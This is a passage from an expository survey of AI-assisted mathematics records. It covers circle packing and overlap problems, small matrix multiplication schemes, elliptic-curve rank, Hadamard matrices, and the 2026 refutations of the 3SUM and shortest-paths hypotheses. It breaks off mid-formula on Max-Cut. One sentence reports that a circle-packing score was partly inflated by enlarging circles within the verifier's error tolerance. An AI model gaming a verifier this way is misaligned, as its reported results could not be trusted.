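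However, the fit excludes every setting that scored 0.97 or more. For the circle-packing problem, this cut-off is about 2.56, while systems competing for the record score above 2.635. The smooth law therefore describes how quickly a system approaches the record but gives little information about how it might break it. Individual runs were also less smooth than the averages. On the other two problems, several runs of 512 rounds got stuck at low scores.

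### Successive records on the same problems

AlphaEvolve is closed, so other researchers built their own versions and tested them on the same problems. ShinkaEvolve is an open system that aims to use few model calls. ThetaEvolve also trains the language model during the search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) extended this with TTT-Discover, which trains an open model on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. This costs about $500.

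Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but setting a record takes only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover instead maximises $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$, where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one model always scores 0.9, while another scores 1.0 once in ten attempts and 0.5 otherwise. The first has the higher average reward (0.9 against 0.55), but with β = 50 the second has the higher value of TTT-Discover's objective (47.7 against 45).

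Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions and build on one another's work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, present Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME), which leaves the model unchanged and gives it written notes on what has worked. In their comparison, TTME used 83 to 85 per cent less computation than training.

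The table tracks three problems across these systems. The circle packing problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, and keep the highest count of any difference a − b as low as possible, where a is in A and b is in B. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce no difference more than once. The score is the highest count divided by n, for very large n. A step function that describes how densely A fills each part of the range gives an upper bound on the best score.

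| Source of the result | Date | Circle packing (higher is better) | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | before AlphaEvolve | – | 0.380927 | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | 2.635862 | 0.380924 | 1.50530 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2025 | 2.635982 | – | – |
| AlphaEvolve, later runs | November 2025 | 2.635983 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 |
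| ThetaEvolve | 2025 | 2.635983 | – | 1.50314 |
| TTT-Discover | January 2026 | 2.635983 | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |
| EinsteinArena | by May 2026 | no improvement | 0.380871 | 1.50286 |
| SimpleTES | 2026 | – | 0.380868 | – |
| TTME | October 2026 | – | 0.380862 | 1.50275 |

Circle packing results seem to have reached their limit. Several systems reached the same value to six decimals, which suggests that the packing is optimal but doesn't prove it. *FrugalEvo* (2026) reports 2.635996 for $1.68, which differs from the earlier value by half a millionth per circle, but part of the reported value comes from enlarging the circles slightly within the verifier's error tolerance. Progress on this problem is now in cost, since small, cheap models reach a value that once required a closed system.

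On the minimum overlap problem, the largest AI gain came after progress had seemed to stop. AlphaEvolve improved the human record by 0.000003, and its later runs produced no visible improvement. TTT-Discover then gained another 0.000048 using a 600-step asymmetric function, whereas AlphaEvolve had used a 95-step symmetric one. Later gains total 0.000014. Together, the AI results have closed about 3 per cent of the gap between the human record and the proven lower bound of 0.379005. The true value could be close to 0.3808, or the systems could be approaching the limit of what step functions of this kind can achieve.

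The autocorrelation results show more regular diminishing returns. AlphaEvolve's first and later runs together account for about 94 per cent of the total improvement. The best proven lower bound, 1.28, is also too far from the best result found to show whether much improvement is still possible.

Progress can also jump after a long period without improvement. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, the record stood at 582 for about 40 years before mathematicians raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve reached 593, and agents on EinsteinArena initially reached 594. One agent replaced the scoring formula with a smoother one and reduced the remaining overlap to almost nothing. It then found that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were nearly whole, and rounding them gave an exact solution. The same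 technique led to 600. The agents' solutions shared 496 spheres in a highly regular arrangement, and a search for other arrangements with similar structure gave 604.

Less studied instances can still yield large gains from very little computation. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, improved the records for ten circle counts between 101 and 114 by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent. Each record took at most 15 rounds, and the model calls for the whole project cost $27.72. The flat curve for 26 circles therefore reflects how thoroughly people and machines have worked on that case.

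### Is the loop doing the work?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem and models from the same family. The first method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, regardless of score, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected the comparison.

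Simple sampling also did well with a larger budget. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew 25,600 independent samples from the model behind TTT-Discover, and the best gave a minimum overlap of 0.380906, better than AlphaEvolve's. But on the autocorrelation problem, the best sample scored 1.51004, worse than the human record. In eleven dimensions, Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods found only 438 kissing spheres, and ShinkaEvolve found 402. Xing and colleagues measured a clear benefit from repeated refinement on some problems, up to about a tenth of the best published score. Selection and feedback evidently help, but how much depends on the problem and the budget.

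The way people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one problem, an uncertainty inequality, so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods had gotten no lower than 0.3521 before the change, and they reached 0.3482 after it on the same $20 budget. Prompts also had a strong effect. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

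Reported records make these systems look more reliable than they are. Xing and colleagues object that most papers give only the best of an unstated number of runs, and that effort per run ranges from about 150 model calls to more than 200,000 candidate programs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) shows that a few lucky runs can determine the top scores, and that on some tasks the leading search strategy depends on the budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025) acknowledges that outsiders cannot run AlphaEvolve under the same conditions, so comparisons with it have to rely on its published numbers.

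Conventional optimisation can also compete with AlphaEvolve. After AlphaEvolve raised the bound for a second autocorrelation problem from 0.8892 to 0.8962, two mathematicians reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961 by combining such methods with other heuristics. On the first autocorrelation problem, the mathematician Damek Davis tried a range of optimisation methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result. Georgiev and colleagues accept that experts could probably have matched some of their improvements with traditional tools, but they say AlphaEvolve took only a few hours to set up for a typical problem, so a small team could try it on dozens of problems.

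A problem about factorials offers a rare chance to compare program search with known optima. The goal is to write N! as a product of N factors with the smallest factor as large as possible. For example, 4! is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, with a smallest factor of 2. AlphaEvolve improved on an existing program for 20 listed values of N between 140 and 510. Exact calculations by integer programming later showed that ten of these results were optimal and the other ten were 1 to 3 below the optimum. A new record from program search may therefore be beatable, even on a problem that a conventional method can solve exactly.

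### Small margins and the choice of problems

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). AlphaEvolve impressed him more because of its breadth and how few samples it needs, but in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) he doubted that its mathematical results were important. Raising the record from 592 to 593 kissing spheres closed only 0.36 per cent of the gap to the proven upper bound of 868. He found the theoretical work behind the earlier record of 592 more interesting. The later improvement to 604 is harder to dismiss as small, and it came from recognising a structure, which is closer to what Davis valued.

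Davis also complained that Google DeepMind had described the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, but not the 37 or more on which it had not. Davis's second complaint was that the company had not reported how much human work or computation the results took. Georgiev and colleagues answered the first complaint by including every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly.

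Their study also confirms how much human advice mattered. In one test on Nikodym sets in a plane with $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets only about $q \log q$ points smaller than the whole plane. The researchers then told it that a reduction of about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found reductions of that order and eventually matched the known result.

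The choice of problems also favoured program search. The method needs a verifier that scores a slightly better attempt above a slightly worse one, and Georgiev and colleagues chose mostly problems with such a score. They found AlphaEvolve best at results already within reach of known techniques, where nobody had taken the time to find the right combination, and judged it probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. On most problems, it could also improve only one of the two bounds. It could show that 593 spheres fit, but the researchers had no comparable way of using it to lower the upper bound of 868.

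## Record objects: small matrix multiplication, elliptic-curve rank and the Hadamard matrix of order 668

Judging whether AI has changed the pace of discovery requires problems with dated records from before AI. Three well-known searches have such records: the searches for ways to multiply small matrices with as few multiplications as possible, for elliptic curves of high rank, and for Hadamard matrices of sizes where none had been found.

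### Multiplying 2 × 2 matrices with seven products

The schoolbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e & f\\ g & h\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} ae+bg & af+bh\\ ce+dg & cf+dh\end{pmatrix}$$

In 1969 Volker Strassen found that seven products are enough:

$$\begin{aligned} p_1&=(a+d)(e+h) & p_2&=(c+d)e & p_3&=a(f-h) & p_4&=d(g-e)\\ p_5&=(a+b)h & p_6&=(c-a)(e+f) & p_7&=(b-d)(g+h) \end{aligned}$$

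The top row of the answer is $p_1+p_4-p_5+p_7$ and $p_3+p_5$, and the bottom row is $p_2+p_4$ and $p_1-p_2+p_3+p_6$. For example, $p_3+p_5$ is af − ah + ah + bh, which simplifies to af + bh.

Strassen's scheme needs more additions than the schoolbook method, so it helps only when the letters stand for large blocks of numbers, which take much longer to multiply than to add. The scheme works for blocks because it never swaps the order of two factors. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using the scheme twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In general, a scheme that uses R multiplications for k × k matrices can multiply n × n matrices in about $n^{\log_k R}$ steps. For Strassen's scheme, the exponent is about 2.807.

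Researchers search for such schemes by writing matrix multiplication as a tensor, here a table of numbers with three dimensions. For 2 × 2 matrices, the table has 4 × 4 × 4 cells. Each cell corresponds to one entry of the first matrix, one of the second and one of the answer. It contains 1 if the product of the first two entries is a term in the third, and 0 otherwise. Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to a simple table built from three lists. For $p_5=(a+b)h$, the lists are (1, 1, 0, 0) for the entries of the first matrix, (0, 0, 0, 1) for those of the second, and (−1, 1, 0, 0) for the places in the answer where $p_5$ appears. A scheme with R multiplications is a tensor decomposition, a way to write the full table as a sum of R simple ones. Checking a decomposition takes only additions, but finding the shortest one for an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard.

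The search is over for 2 × 2 matrices, which need at least seven multiplications. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) credits Winograd, and Hopcroft and Kerr, with proving this. It also notes that de Groote later showed that every seven-multiplication scheme is essentially equivalent to Strassen's.

### The 4 × 4 record

Nobody improved on 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices until 2022, when Google DeepMind published AlphaTensor. This system treats the search as a single-player game. The player starts with the full table, subtracts one simple table per move, and tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move corresponds to one multiplication. In arithmetic modulo 2, the 4 × 4 game has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ possible moves at every turn, too many for any program to examine, so a neural network learns from earlier games which moves to try.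 AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in this arithmetic with 47 multiplications.

Arithmetic modulo 2 has only the numbers 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 equals 0. A scheme for it can leave unwanted terms such as 2ae, which vanish modulo 2 but not for ordinary numbers. The record for ordinary numbers therefore stayed at 49 multiplications until May 2025, when the program-search system AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48. That scheme uses complex numbers, so each multiplication requires more computation when the matrices are real. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a scheme that doesn't need complex numbers.

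| Multiplications | Date | Number system | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | – | any | Schoolbook |
| 49 | 1969 | any | Strassen's scheme used twice |
| 47 | 2022 | modulo 2 | AlphaTensor |
| 48 | May 2025 | complex numbers | AlphaEvolve |
| 48 | June 2025 | no complex numbers needed | Follow-up to AlphaEvolve |

These records are still far from the proven limit. Markus Bläser showed in 2003 that multiplying 4 × 4 matrices takes at least 34 multiplications in any of these number systems. AlphaEvolve's method, with 48, closed one-fifteenth of the gap between 49 and 34, and AlphaTensor's, with 47, closed two-fifteenths of it modulo 2. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the 48-multiplication method lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792, and the 47-multiplication method lowers it to 2.777.

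AI ended periods of 53 and 56 years without improvement, but one improvement in each number system is not enough to establish a new rate of progress. There have been more improvements for larger matrices, and most of the recent ones came from programs without neural networks.

### Flip graphs overtake AlphaTensor

AlphaTensor also lowered the record for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 with a much simpler program. It starts from a valid scheme and makes random changes that keep it valid.

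Suppose a scheme contains the products pq and pr, which share the factor p. It adds pq to one group of entries in the answer, C, and pr to another, D. The program can instead add pq to both groups and p(r − q) to D, a change called a flip. The answer is the same because pq + p(r − q) = pr. If q and r are equal, the second product is zero and the scheme needs one multiplication fewer. The flip graph is the network of all schemes for a given matrix size, with a link between any two that differ by one flip.

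*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes how others improved this search. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a move that splits one product into two, which temporarily makes the scheme worse but helps the program escape dead ends. Moosbauer and Poole searched only symmetric schemes, a much smaller set, and reduced the 5 × 5 record to 93 products. The records modulo 2 for 5 × 5, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 matrices now come from flip-graph programs.

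Medley and colleagues rewrote the search for graphics processors. Their program makes more than a billion changes per second, about 380 times as many as the previous graphics-processor program made on 7 × 7 matrices. In September 2026 it lowered the 7 × 7 record from 248 multiplications to 245. The 380-fold increase in speed came with a 1.2 per cent reduction in multiplications, although the program also used a more general type of flip. On 4 × 4 matrices, it matched the existing record modulo 2 but did not beat it.

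Progress on small matrix multiplication sped up after 2022. Learned systems made the largest single improvements at 4 × 4, while a new kind of random search and faster hardware account for most of the progress at larger sizes. AlphaTensor may have contributed indirectly by drawing attention to the problem.

### Very large matrices

Progress on very large matrices followed a different pattern. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell from about 2.376 in 1990 to about 2.371 in 2024. OpenAI's proof in November 2026 then lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 30 times as large as the one between 1990 and 2024.

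The new proof starts from polynomials, which are easier to multiply than matrices. Two polynomials with $a$ coefficients each need only $2a-1$ multiplications, because one can evaluate both at $2a-1$ points, multiply the values and reconstruct the product. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) give a simplified version of the argument in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. They define a measure of how much matrix multiplication one can extract from many copies of polynomial multiplication. On a suitable scale, this measure is at least $a^{4/3}$ and at most $(2a-1)^{3/\omega}$, where $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The upper bound can stay above the lower bound for large $a$ only if $3/\omega$ is at least $4/3$, so $\omega$ is at most $9/4$.

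The crucial idea is an inequality that lets one add up the contributions of separate parts of a tensor even when the parts share one of its three dimensions. Doğan and colleagues apply it to a tensor that Strassen studied in 1987 and, in a few lines, get an exponent below 2.3212, which is better than decades of increasingly elaborate calculations had produced. The improvement therefore came from a new idea and didn't require a larger computation.

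No 4 × 4 scheme could have led to this result, because an exponent of 9/4 would require a scheme with at most 22 multiplications, and Bläser's bound shows that at least 34 are needed. Charts of the 4 × 4 record and of the exponent therefore describe different achievements.

### The rank of an elliptic curve

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation $y^2=x^3+Ax+B$ with fixed numbers A and B. Number theorists study its rational points, the points where x and y are both fractions. A line through two rational points usually meets the curve at a third, and the tangent at a rational point usually meets it at another. For example, the tangent to $y^2=x^3-2$ at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000). Starting from (3, 5), one can reach every rational point on this curve by repeating these steps and reflecting points in the x-axis, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank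 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points.

Checking a high rank is much easier than finding one. Given a list of points, a program computes a number called the height pairing for each pair and arranges these numbers in a square table. If the determinant of the table is not zero, the points are independent, so the rank is at least the number of points on the list. Ruling out further independent points is harder, so records are usually lower bounds. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) reports an argument by Hackfort that the current record curve has rank exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

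The record rose from 12 in 1982 to 24 in 2000. Noam Elkies of Harvard University made the next big step, using a method that *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) describes in detail. He replaced A and B with polynomials in a variable t, so that each value of t gives a different curve. He chose the polynomials so that 17 formulas in t give rational points on every curve in the family. These points are independent on the family as a whole, and 17 is the most that a family of this type, known as a K3 surface, can have. He then searched for values of t at which the curve has many additional points, and at t = −9529/5471 he found a curve with 28 independent points.

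He found this curve on 1 May 2006, the same day as one of rank at least 27, and had found curves of rank at least 25 and 26 in the previous ten days. The published record therefore jumped from 24 to 28. This jump came from a better family of curves. The record reached 29 more than 18 years later, in August 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun searched the same family further and found another curve.

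### From 29 to 32 in 2026

In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell found elliptic curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31 within a few days. According to Bischoff's *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, they used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, although both already knew the subject well. Howell submitted the rank-31 curve on 23 August, according to its entry on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, *curve #302*.

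Elkies checked both curves and found that neither belongs to his 2006 family. Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method when Elkies wrote about the curves on 25 August. By 17 October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had regained the record with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon. Andrej Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent points on the curve.

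| Rank at least | Date | Found by | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2000 | Martin and McMillen | – |
| 28 | May 2006 | Elkies | New family with 17 built-in points |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Klagsbrun | Further search of the same family |
| 30 and 31 | August 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude | Curves outside that family |
| 32 | by 17 October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li | AI-assisted search |

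Quanta Magazine's November 2026 article "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" attributes the whole rise in rank from 29 to 32 to AI-assisted searches that used the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. The rank-30 and rank-31 curves lie outside Elkies's family of curves, so the searches that found them presumably applied the technique to other families.

The sequence of records points to some limits. The searches extended an existing method, and people who had spent years on the problem took part in every step. Each new curve is also only one more example. Number theorists still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and a curve of rank 33 would not settle the question.

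Another episode from August 2026 shows more clearly what AI could contribute. Elkies had never published the equation for his family of curves, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. He had described in 2007 how to find it, and expected that someone would work it out as a difficult exercise. The method was known, but the calculation was long and delicate, and nobody completed it for 19 years. A day before the first rank-30 curve appeared, Michael Rubinstein sent Elkies an equation he had reconstructed with the help of Claude and Grok. It passed a strong test, because the family it describes includes the curves of rank 27 and 28.

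Mathematicians raised the rank record by five between 2000 and 2024, and AI-assisted searches raised it by three in about two months in 2026. But earlier records also came in bursts. Elkies found curves of rank 25, 26, 27 and 28 in eleven days once he had the right family, and the record then hardly moved for 18 years. The three steps in 2026 could be a similar burst from a new set of families. Further records would be needed to show a faster long-term trend, and the record was still 32 in late November.

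### What a Hadamard matrix is

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of the columns. This one has order 4, meaning four rows and four columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & +\\ + & - & + & -\\ + & + & - & -\\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}$$

The second and third rows, for instance, agree in the first and last columns and disagree in the other two. Multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. Engineers use these matrices in error-correcting codes. NASA used one of order 32 to send photographs from the Mariner 9 spacecraft in 1971 (Cook, *Hadamard Codes and Sphere Packing*).

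Apart from orders 1 and 2, a Hadamard matrix can exist only if its order is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4, but known constructions leave gaps. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) surveys these constructions. Sylvester's method combines Hadamard matrices of orders a and b into one of order ab. Paley's methods use a prime or prime power q and give order q + 1 if q leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and order 2(q + 1) if it leaves remainder 1.

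All of these methods fail for 668. Since 668 is 4 × 167 and 167 is prime, it is not the product of two smaller possible Hadamard orders. Paley's first method would need q = 667, which is 23 × 29, and his second would need q = 333, which is 9 × 37, but neither is a prime power. Other constructions covered every smaller order by 2005, which left 668 as the smallest undecided case.

### Four sequences instead of a full table

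A table of order 668 has 446,224 entries, far too many to search directly. Researchers reduce the problem by building most of the table from four smaller square blocks. Each block is circulant, meaning every row is the previous row shifted one place, so the first row determines the whole block. The whole table cannot be a single circulant block, because no circulant Hadamard matrix has an order above 4. Herbert Ryser conjectured this in 1963, and OpenAI proved it in October 2026.

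In the simplest version, the results for the four first rows must add up to zero at every nonzero shift. To compute a row's result at one shift, a program multiplies each entry by the entry that many places further on, wrapping around at the end, and adds up the products. The row (+, +, +) gives 3 at every nonzero shift, and (−, +, +) gives −1. The results for one copy of the first row and three copies of the second therefore add up to zero, which is enough to build a Hadamard matrix of order 12.

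The order-668 matrix found in 2026 uses four rows of length 166 and a border four entries wide. With the border, the four totals must add up to −4 instead of 0 at each of 83 shifts. The four rows have 664 signs to choose, which gives about $10^{200}$ combinations.

A search program can measure how far a candidate is from meeting the 83 conditions, but a near miss does not settle the case. Shalom Eliahou published a kind of near miss for order 668 in 2025, which left the case open. In his matrix, the total for any two different rows is a multiple of 64 but not always zero.

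### Twelve orders in one day

On 12 August 2026 Alpöge, P. Voinov and Saul Reynolds-Haertle announced Hadamard matrices for 668 and the other eleven undecided orders below 2,000. One of these orders was on Epoch AI's list of open problems for testing AI. In his post on X, Alpöge described the work as "weekend fun" with his two colleagues and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, notes that anyone can check the matrix with about 20 lines of code, and he did so on his phone.

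The announcement did not explain how the team found the matrices, which was the criticism Nechita found most convincing. He guessed that the team used new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and a program that kept improving candidates until one was exact. Without a published method, we can't tell how much each of these mattered.

Egan and colleagues verified all twelve matrices and looked for signs of how they were found. All except those of orders 668 and 716 have a symmetry that forces many entries in each row to be equal. At order 1676, for example, each row has 418 entries but only 42 independent signs. In five of the matrices, all four rows also have unusually flat spectra, with no frequency much stronger than any other. Egan and colleagues estimate that at most one in $2^{57}$ comparable solutions would be so flat by chance, so the team that found the matrices probably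 searched only among such rows. They found no sign of either restriction at order 668, which is the most famous of the twelve cases and the least explained.

Neural networks alone had not come close to order 668. *Generating Hadamard matrices with transformers*, from April 2026, trained a network on the results of a local search and used it to suggest new starting points for the search. The method produced many matrices with orders between 100 and 250, and sometimes succeeded where local search from random starts failed. The largest had order 244, and Hadamard matrices of all these orders were already known.

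### The pace before and after August 2026

The history of the smallest undecided order gives a trend to compare with. The table leaves out orders that other methods settled in between.

| Order | Year settled | Years since the previous row | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1962 | – | Computer search over four symmetric blocks |
| 116 | 1966 | 4 | – |
| 268 | 1985 | 19 | Computer search |
| 428 | 2005 | 20 | Four sequences with stricter cancellation rules |
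| 668 | 2026 | 21 | Four blocks and a border, with Claude |

For order 92, a good restriction made the search much smaller. Each of the four blocks has 23 rows, but because the blocks are symmetric, only 12 signs per block are free. That left 48 signs, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, which a 1962 computer could search with further shortcuts. Later steps used both faster computers and new ways to restrict the search.

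Judging by this table alone, the discovery at order 668 came at about the time the human trend would have predicted. The change in pace is visible only if the other orders are counted too. Before 2026, researchers settled difficult cases one or two at a time, such as 764 in 2008 and 1004 in 2014, whereas the August announcement settled twelve at once.

According to Egan and colleagues, 133 orders up to 10,000 were still undecided apart from those twelve, and researchers had settled 38 of them by October. The smallest of the 95 that remain is 2396. Egan and colleagues settled sixteen of the 38 themselves, although other people had already posted matrices for some of those sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the programs for several of their searches.

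Some of these gains required no new search. Kishan Kumar constructed matrices for thirteen orders from an existing theorem about products, and someone else's matrix for order 2292 automatically gave one for order 9172. Because one new matrix can settle several orders, the number of orders settled overstates the number of separate discoveries.

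## Hardness limits that AI results moved or proved

For most of the record objects above, nobody knows how much improvement is still possible. Complexity theory does set limits for many kinds of algorithm, and people who expect AI progress on combinatorial problems to level off often cite them. Some of these limits are only hypotheses, and theorists believe them because decades of attempts have failed to beat a particular running time. In autumn 2026, AI systems refuted several of these hypotheses and proved a major conjecture about the limits of approximation.

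### How a hardness hypothesis works

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. In the list −7, −4, 1, 6, 8, for instance, −7, 1 and 6 do. The textbook algorithm sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two partners, using one pointer that starts at the smallest number and another that starts at the largest. If the three numbers add up to more than zero, the right pointer moves down, and if they add up to less, the left pointer moves up. Each number needs at most about n moves, so the algorithm takes about $n^2$ steps.

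All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of junctions in a road network. The classical algorithm checks whether a detour through any third junction would shorten each route, which takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ junctions.

Under the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm can solve 3SUM in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for any fixed ε above zero. The shortest-paths hypothesis is the same, but with $n^{3-\varepsilon}$ steps. Researchers had found faster algorithms for both problems, but the savings grew more slowly than any positive power of n, so they did not contradict the hypotheses.

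Such hypotheses matter because of reductions, which translate one problem into another. For example, 3SUM can be translated into the problem of deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line. Each number x in the 3SUM list becomes the point (x, x³), and three different points of this kind lie on a line exactly when their x-values add up to zero. The numbers −7, 1 and 6 add up to zero, and their points (−7, −343), (1, 1) and (6, 216) lie on a line with slope 43. A much faster algorithm for the geometric problem would therefore give a much faster algorithm for 3SUM, so if 3SUM is hard, the geometric problem is hard too.

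Theorists used reductions like this to explain why they were stuck on a wide range of problems. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, described the 3SUM hypothesis as central to the field. Co-author Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT helped to refute it soon afterwards.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses are false

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that solve 3SUM in about $n^{1.9992}$ steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about $n^{2.9995}$. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, which underlies these results, in a session that used 16 million output tokens and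 no human input. Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two theorists in September, and they simplified and extended it. A model later checked the main results in Lean.

The algorithm multiplies an N × D matrix by a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N. The product has $N^2$ entries, but only $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ of them are needed. Computing each needed entry separately takes D multiplications, or $N^2\sqrt{D}$ in total. Fast matrix multiplication computes the whole product in slightly more than $N^2$ steps. The new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps, fewer than it would take to write down the whole product.

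Fast matrix multiplication repeats a scheme like Strassen's on smaller and smaller blocks, so the calculation branches like a tree, with the actual multiplications at the tips. The new algorithm skips every branch that doesn't lead to a wanted entry. This saves little if each entry needs its own multiplications, but with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, many entries share them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities and failed.

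The rest of the proof uses existing reductions. Theorists had reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to this sort of matrix problem to show that the matrix problem was hard. Once the matrix problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions gave algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. The gains are so small because the reductions lose part of the speedup at each stage, which didn't matter when their only purpose was to prove hardness.

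For a billion numbers, the old running time divided by the new one is

$$\frac{n^2}{n^{1.9992}} = n^{0.0008} = 10^{0.0072} \approx 1.017,$$

so the gain is about 1.7 per cent if we ignore constants. Doubling the speed would take a list of $2^{1250}$ numbers. For shortest paths among a million junctions, the gain is about 0.7 per cent. Even these figures are too generous, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants as enormous. Older methods that save a factor of log n would also do better on any list that a computer could store. By the same crude count, the new algorithm overtakes a saving of that size only at around $2^{17{,}600}$ numbers.

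A chart of how many numbers a computer can handle in an hour would therefore look the same before and after October 2026. But the exponent dropped below 2 for the first time, and the two theorists expect it can go lower. They left out slightly better versions to keep the paper simple.

The effect on other problems depends on the direction of the reduction. Problems equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths, such as finding the second-shortest route between two places, get faster algorithms too. Many other problems, such as deciding whether any three points in a set lie on a line, had only been shown to be at least as hard as 3SUM. A faster algorithm for 3SUM does not speed these up, but it does remove the evidence that they were hard. The best known algorithm for the three-point problem still takes about $n^2$ steps.

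Some hypotheses survived because the technique does not extend to them. It gives no comparable gain for finding four numbers that add up to zero, and it works only when the matrices are very narrow. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also listed as unaffected the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that satisfiability with arbitrarily long clauses needs close to $2^n$ steps. Later that month, the refutation of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis disproved it as well.

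People found that second refutation much harder to follow. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand the proof, and that he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team rewrote it before publication. Szeider also examined what the Lean proof covers and found that it states the intended result correctly, though for a slightly slower algorithm that is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

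### Approximation limits and Max-Cut

Other limits concern how good a quickly found solution can be. The Max-Cut problem is to split the nodes of a graph into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between the sides. In a ring of five nodes, the best split cuts four of the five edges. Finding the best split is NP-hard in general, but assigning each node to a side by coin toss cuts half the edges on average.

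The best known guarantee comes from an algorithm that Goemans and Williamson published in 1995. It gives every node an arrow of length 1 and turns the arrows so that linked nodes point in directions as opposite as possible. An edge whose arrows are at an angle θ scores

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2},$$

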